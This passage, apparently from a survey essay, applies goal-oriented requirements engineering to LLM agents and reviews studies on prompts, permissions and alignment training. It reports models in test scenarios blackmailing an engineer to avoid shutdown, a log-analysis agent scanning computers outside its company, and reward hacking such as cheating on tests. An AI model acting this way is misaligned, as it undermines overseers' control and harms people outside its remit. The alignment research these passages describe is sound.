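In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) try to specify what the agent should reason about. They begin with an agent that helps bank managers review their staff's performance. When a manager asked why one region had reached only 80% of its deposit target, the agent repeated the figure, added a few others and advised the team to improve them. It had access to the right data, but nobody had specified what an explanation should contain.

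In 4D-ARE, experts sort the questions that matter to a decision-maker into four groups: results, the actions of staff, the resources available to them, and outside conditions such as competition. The team then writes down five layers of information:

1. the questions the agent should monitor
2. the causal chains that connect them
3. the data source for each question
4. rules for interpreting figures and making recommendations
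5. prohibitions, such as never recommending a promotion or dismissal

These layers become a prompt, which was about 200 lines long in the bank pilot. When deposits fall short, the prompt directs the agent to check visits to customers, then the products they hold, and later staffing and competition.

Yu and Zhao argue that GORE needs this adaptation because it assumes consistent agents and produces specifications for code. They replace the goal hierarchy with causal chains, softgoals with interpretation rules and obstacles with prohibitions. Two of these replacements lose information. The subgoals in a refinement must be enough to satisfy the parent goal, whereas a causal chain records only which factors experts believe influence others. More visits might raise deposits, but not by enough to reach the target. Prohibitions correspond to Avoid goals, which KAOS already has, rather than to obstacles.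 An obstacle to such a goal might be a manager's question that leads the agent to recommend a dismissal.

The pilot compared the prompt with a general instruction to help managers understand performance:

| Average per answer | General instruction | 4D-ARE |
|---|---|---|
| Groups covered, out of four | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Causes named | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Specific recommendations | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Violations of prohibitions | 2.1 | 0.1 |

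Yu and Zhao wrote the 20 test questions themselves and had one person count the results, which they present as preliminary. The comparison also favours 4D-ARE because its prompt includes an instruction to cover all four groups. Any detailed prompt might have beaten a single general instruction.

More seriously, the test counted causes without checking whether they were true. In one sample answer, the agent calls infrequent visits the "primary driver" of slow growth. The data show only that visits were 28% below average; the causal link comes from the experts' chain. The prompt led the agent to present a domain assumption as a finding, and a manager who reads the answer can't tell that it didn't come from the data.

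### Discovering requirements from behaviour

*Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* treats the problem as new. It argues that KAOS and the agent-oriented method Tropos assume rational agents whose reasoning engineers write by hand, whereas a language model behaves less predictably and engineers shape its behaviour indirectly. The researchers therefore studied what teams do in practice and used their findings to build a theory called Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery (BARD).

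The researchers interviewed 36 people who had helped to analyse an agent's requirements or decide what it should do, recruiting them through professional contacts, referrals and a LinkedIn post. Twenty-six were developers, and 19 worked for consultancies or other companies with external clients. Twenty-two worked in Europe and 14 in Canada or the United States. Two or three researchers conducted each interview, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

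The study used grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop categories from interviews instead of testing a theory they already have. The researchers labelled the transcripts line by line, looked for gaps in the emerging categories and recruited people who might fill them. They went through this cycle three times, and the last 11 interviews added no new properties or relationships. Six participants then reviewed and confirmed the theory, with minor changes to how it described the transitions between phases.

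BARD describes a loop with four phases. A tension between two demands moves the team from each phase to the next:

| Phase | What the team does | Tension | Usual resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Clarifies the need and decides which parts require an agent | The prompt is both a requirement and part of the implementation | Treat it as a requirements decision within a technical discussion |
| Build | Writes the prompt and chooses the model and tools | Tight control makes the agent less useful | Accept some unpredictability and set limits according to risk |
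| Evaluate | Judges behaviour with test sets, unusual cases and repeated runs | The people who build the agent do not decide whether to accept it | Give the client the last word |
| Discover | Turns failures into requirements | A fixed specification can't anticipate every failure | Restate requirements as evaluation criteria for the next round |

The agent's unpredictability affects the whole loop, as does who in the organisation takes part and makes decisions. Participants added that rules such as the EU AI Act can block or change a requirement before anyone evaluates the agent.

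The requirements also differ from those of ordinary software. Interviewees specified how deeply a model should reason, what it may do on its own and what persona it should adopt. They usually asked for a capability, such as a certain speed, and left the choice of model open. One said that using a top model for a simple classification wastes money when another costs a third or a tenth as much. Participants who reviewed the theory stressed that the prompt often replaces a separate requirements document.

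Failures revealed requirements that nobody had written down. One agent, built to analyse logs, took its "analyst" persona so literally that it began writing scripts to scan computers outside the company. The interviewee proposed completely rewriting its prompt. Another team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement to avoid unfounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. In one small project, however, a simple specification written at the start turned out to be almost right.

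The researchers accept that iteration is nothing new. They think agents differ in that the requirement changes from a specification into criteria for acceptable behaviour. But the team that classified Brazilian citizens' proposals also discovered requirements by looking at its program's output, and engineers using REAL revise goals after failed tests of a pedestrian detector. The study has no comparison group of teams building other software, so it can't separate the effect of language models from that of vague clients. The researchers also didn't inspect any prompts or test sets to check what interviewees told them. They expect the theory to fit less well in heavily regulated fields and very large organisations.

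The contrast with KAOS is also overstated. KAOS analysts assign goals to ambulance crews and investigators, whose reasoning engineers don't write either. A goal model could even improve BARD's last phase. After the scanning incident, a team might add the criterion "does not scan outside computers". An analyst who asked why that criterion matters would arrive at its parent goal, that the agent affects only the company's own systems. That goal also rules out sending the logs to an outside service, which the agent has not yet tried.

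### What an agent may do alone

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) argues that teams should specify how much authority an agent has. Teams currently scatter these decisions across prompts and tool definitions, where stakeholders are unlikely to review them.

A team first has to justify using an agent. It checks whether the steps cannot be set in advance, the information is unstructured, the task requires actions in several systems, people can check progress, the risk is limited, and the agent has a measurable advantage over simpler options. A system that prepares hospital patients for discharge passes all six tests, but a proposed code-review agent fails four, so a single call to a model is the better design for code review.

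The hospital system consists of a coordinating agent and three specialised ones. Its authority has three levels:

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| May do alone | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, look up appointments |
| Must ask | Draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, with any medication discrepancies flagged |
| Must never do | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |

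Suppose the hospital lists a drug that is missing from the pharmacy's records. The medication agent finds the difference and reports it to the coordinator, which may mention it in a draft. If the conflict remains after a set number of attempts, the coordinator must hand it to a clinician. The system must also stop if chart data are still missing after two hours. It deletes its working notes when the patient's episode of care ends, and the hospital retests these limits whenever it upgrades the model.

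Arora and colleagues write that i* and KAOS lack constructs for levels of permission, memory and handover, but KAOS can already express much of this. An analyst could assign drafting to the agent and approval to the clinician, write an Avoid goal to stop the agent from signing orders, and set a deadline for deleting the notes. The proposal's advantage is that it prompts teams to make these decisions and record them together.

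A list of permitted actions also depends on domain assumptions. If the hospital's patient website displays every document as soon as someone saves it, the agent could save a draft, as it is allowed to, and the patient could read instructions that no clinician has approved. An analyst who started from the goal "patients receive only approved instructions" would have a reason to ask who can see the drafts.

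Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners but have not tested the proposal on a real system. In their example of a measurable advantage, the agent should reduce discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients. Such targets need care. If errors now affect 30% of patients, an agent that changed nothing would still have about a 10% chance of appearing to meet the error target, and one that reduced errors by 20% would have only about an even chance.

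### Unstated goals and the question of actors

Permissions limit what an agent does, but users may not have stated what they want it to achieve. Travis Breaux, Giancarlo Guizzardi and Eric Yu discussed this problem on a panel at the iStar workshop in October 2024. According to the panel's report, *Opportunities and Challenges for GORE in the era of Learning-based AI* (Breaux, Guizzardi et al., 2024), people who ask a model to write an email often do not say what the email is for. A travel plan may leave out travel time between places, and the user may notice only during the trip. Accuracy and recall help little here because there is no single correct email or plan to compare with the output.

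The panel called for more work to uncover such goals. *Generative Goal Modeling* (Sharfuddin and Breaux, 2025) later used GPT-4o to extract goals from interviews about familiar web applications. The model found 62% of the goals that people had identified in the same transcripts, and 72% of the refinement links it proposed between goals were correct. But its instructions allowed only goals traceable to specific phrases, so apart from a few parent goals inferred to group the others, the method can't recover a goal that nobody mentioned. For the travel plan, an analyst would do better to use obstacle analysis and ask how a trip could go wrong.

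The panellists also disagreed about whether AI systems should appear in i* as actors, and did not settle the question. One argument in favour was that i* uses the same kind of actor for people and machines, so analysts don't have to decide in advance who will do what. For example, a software company's customers could talk to an AI agent, or to an employee who consults one, and an analyst can draw both designs and compare the dependencies. The argument against was that people readily see intentions and reasoning where there are none, so it is safer to model AI systems as tools.

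Much of the disagreement disappears if the model separates duties from interests. In KAOS, an analyst needs to describe only what a responsible party can observe and control, and that description fits an AI agent. As with the scheduling program in Eric Yu's meeting example, an analyst can assign goals to a support agent while recording that the customer and the company bear the consequences of a wrong answer. One panellist thought requirements engineers should decide how much freedom each actor gets, human or not.

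### Whether reasons help

If an agent learned the reasons for its instructions, such as their parent goals, it might act better in situations the instructions do not cover. Anthropic tested a related idea in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used fictional scenarios in which an agent can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 did so, averaged over three kinds of scenario:

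| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the model only discusses a dilemma that the user faces, so the examples are very different from the test. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about scenarios similar to the test, and the resulting model also scored best on a broader automated audit. Training directly on similar scenarios generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the training scenarios.

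Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced the model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support teaching reasons but do not isolate their effect. The comparison between the two sets of refusals comes closest, but the researchers produced the better set by instructing the model to be honest, open and respectful of rules, which may have improved its answers in other ways too. For the advice data, the crucial step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, the rate was 19%. But rewriting can change the advice as well as the explanation. A cleaner test would use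 the same answers with and without their explanations.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported much less carry-over. One model was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action, a second on documents about AIs that choose the misaligned one, and a third on neither. The documents included the AIs' reasons. All three models then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first model did best and the second worst. The first two showed no consistent difference on realistic chat tests, and all three had about the same average scores on tests of agents.

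OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic combined its documents with other alignment training in some of its experiments. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs in general, and OpenAI lists teaching a model its own specification as future work. Together, the results suggest that stories with reasons are not enough by themselves.

Most teams that build agents can edit the model's prompt but can't retrain the model. Neither experiment measured whether adding reasons to a prompt helps. A team could find out by running its agent with and without the parent goals in the prompt, on cases the instructions don't mention.

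### Behaviour documents and goal models

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company intends its models to behave, and they apply to every product built on those models. Both companies divide their document into parts to use it. Kutasov and colleagues generated dilemmas from separate sections of the constitution, then had Claude revise its answers using the relevant section. OpenAI writes test prompts for individual clauses of the Model Spec and checks whether each response complies with the clause. This resembles how M3S connects each lowest-level goal to a test result.

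Tests of individual clauses reveal little about how the clauses should be ranked, because a response can comply with one clause and violate another. Suppose a user asks a question that an agent can answer truthfully only by revealing a colleague's illness. The full answer would pass a test of honesty but fail a test of privacy. Analysts using a goal model would record the conflict and ask stakeholders which goal should take priority. Developers who work from a behaviour document need test cases in which two clauses conflict, as well as cases for each clause.

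The reasons in a behaviour document resemble the upward links in a goal model, but a KAOS analyst would also ask whether the listed duties are enough to satisfy the goals above them. The constitution does not directly mention the blackmail scenarios, so good behaviour in them depends on the assumption that the model will apply general principles to unlisted cases. In the experiment with documents and stories, this assumption still failed in 19% of blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can learn the content of the document without fully adopting it.

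Rewards remain the largest unresolved part. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encourage it, and they write that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. A model that learns from both has two specifications that can conflict, as when a coding task rewards cheating on tests but the constitution requires honesty. Developers could look for such conflicts by linking each reward to the clauses it should serve and asking how a model could earn the reward while violating them.
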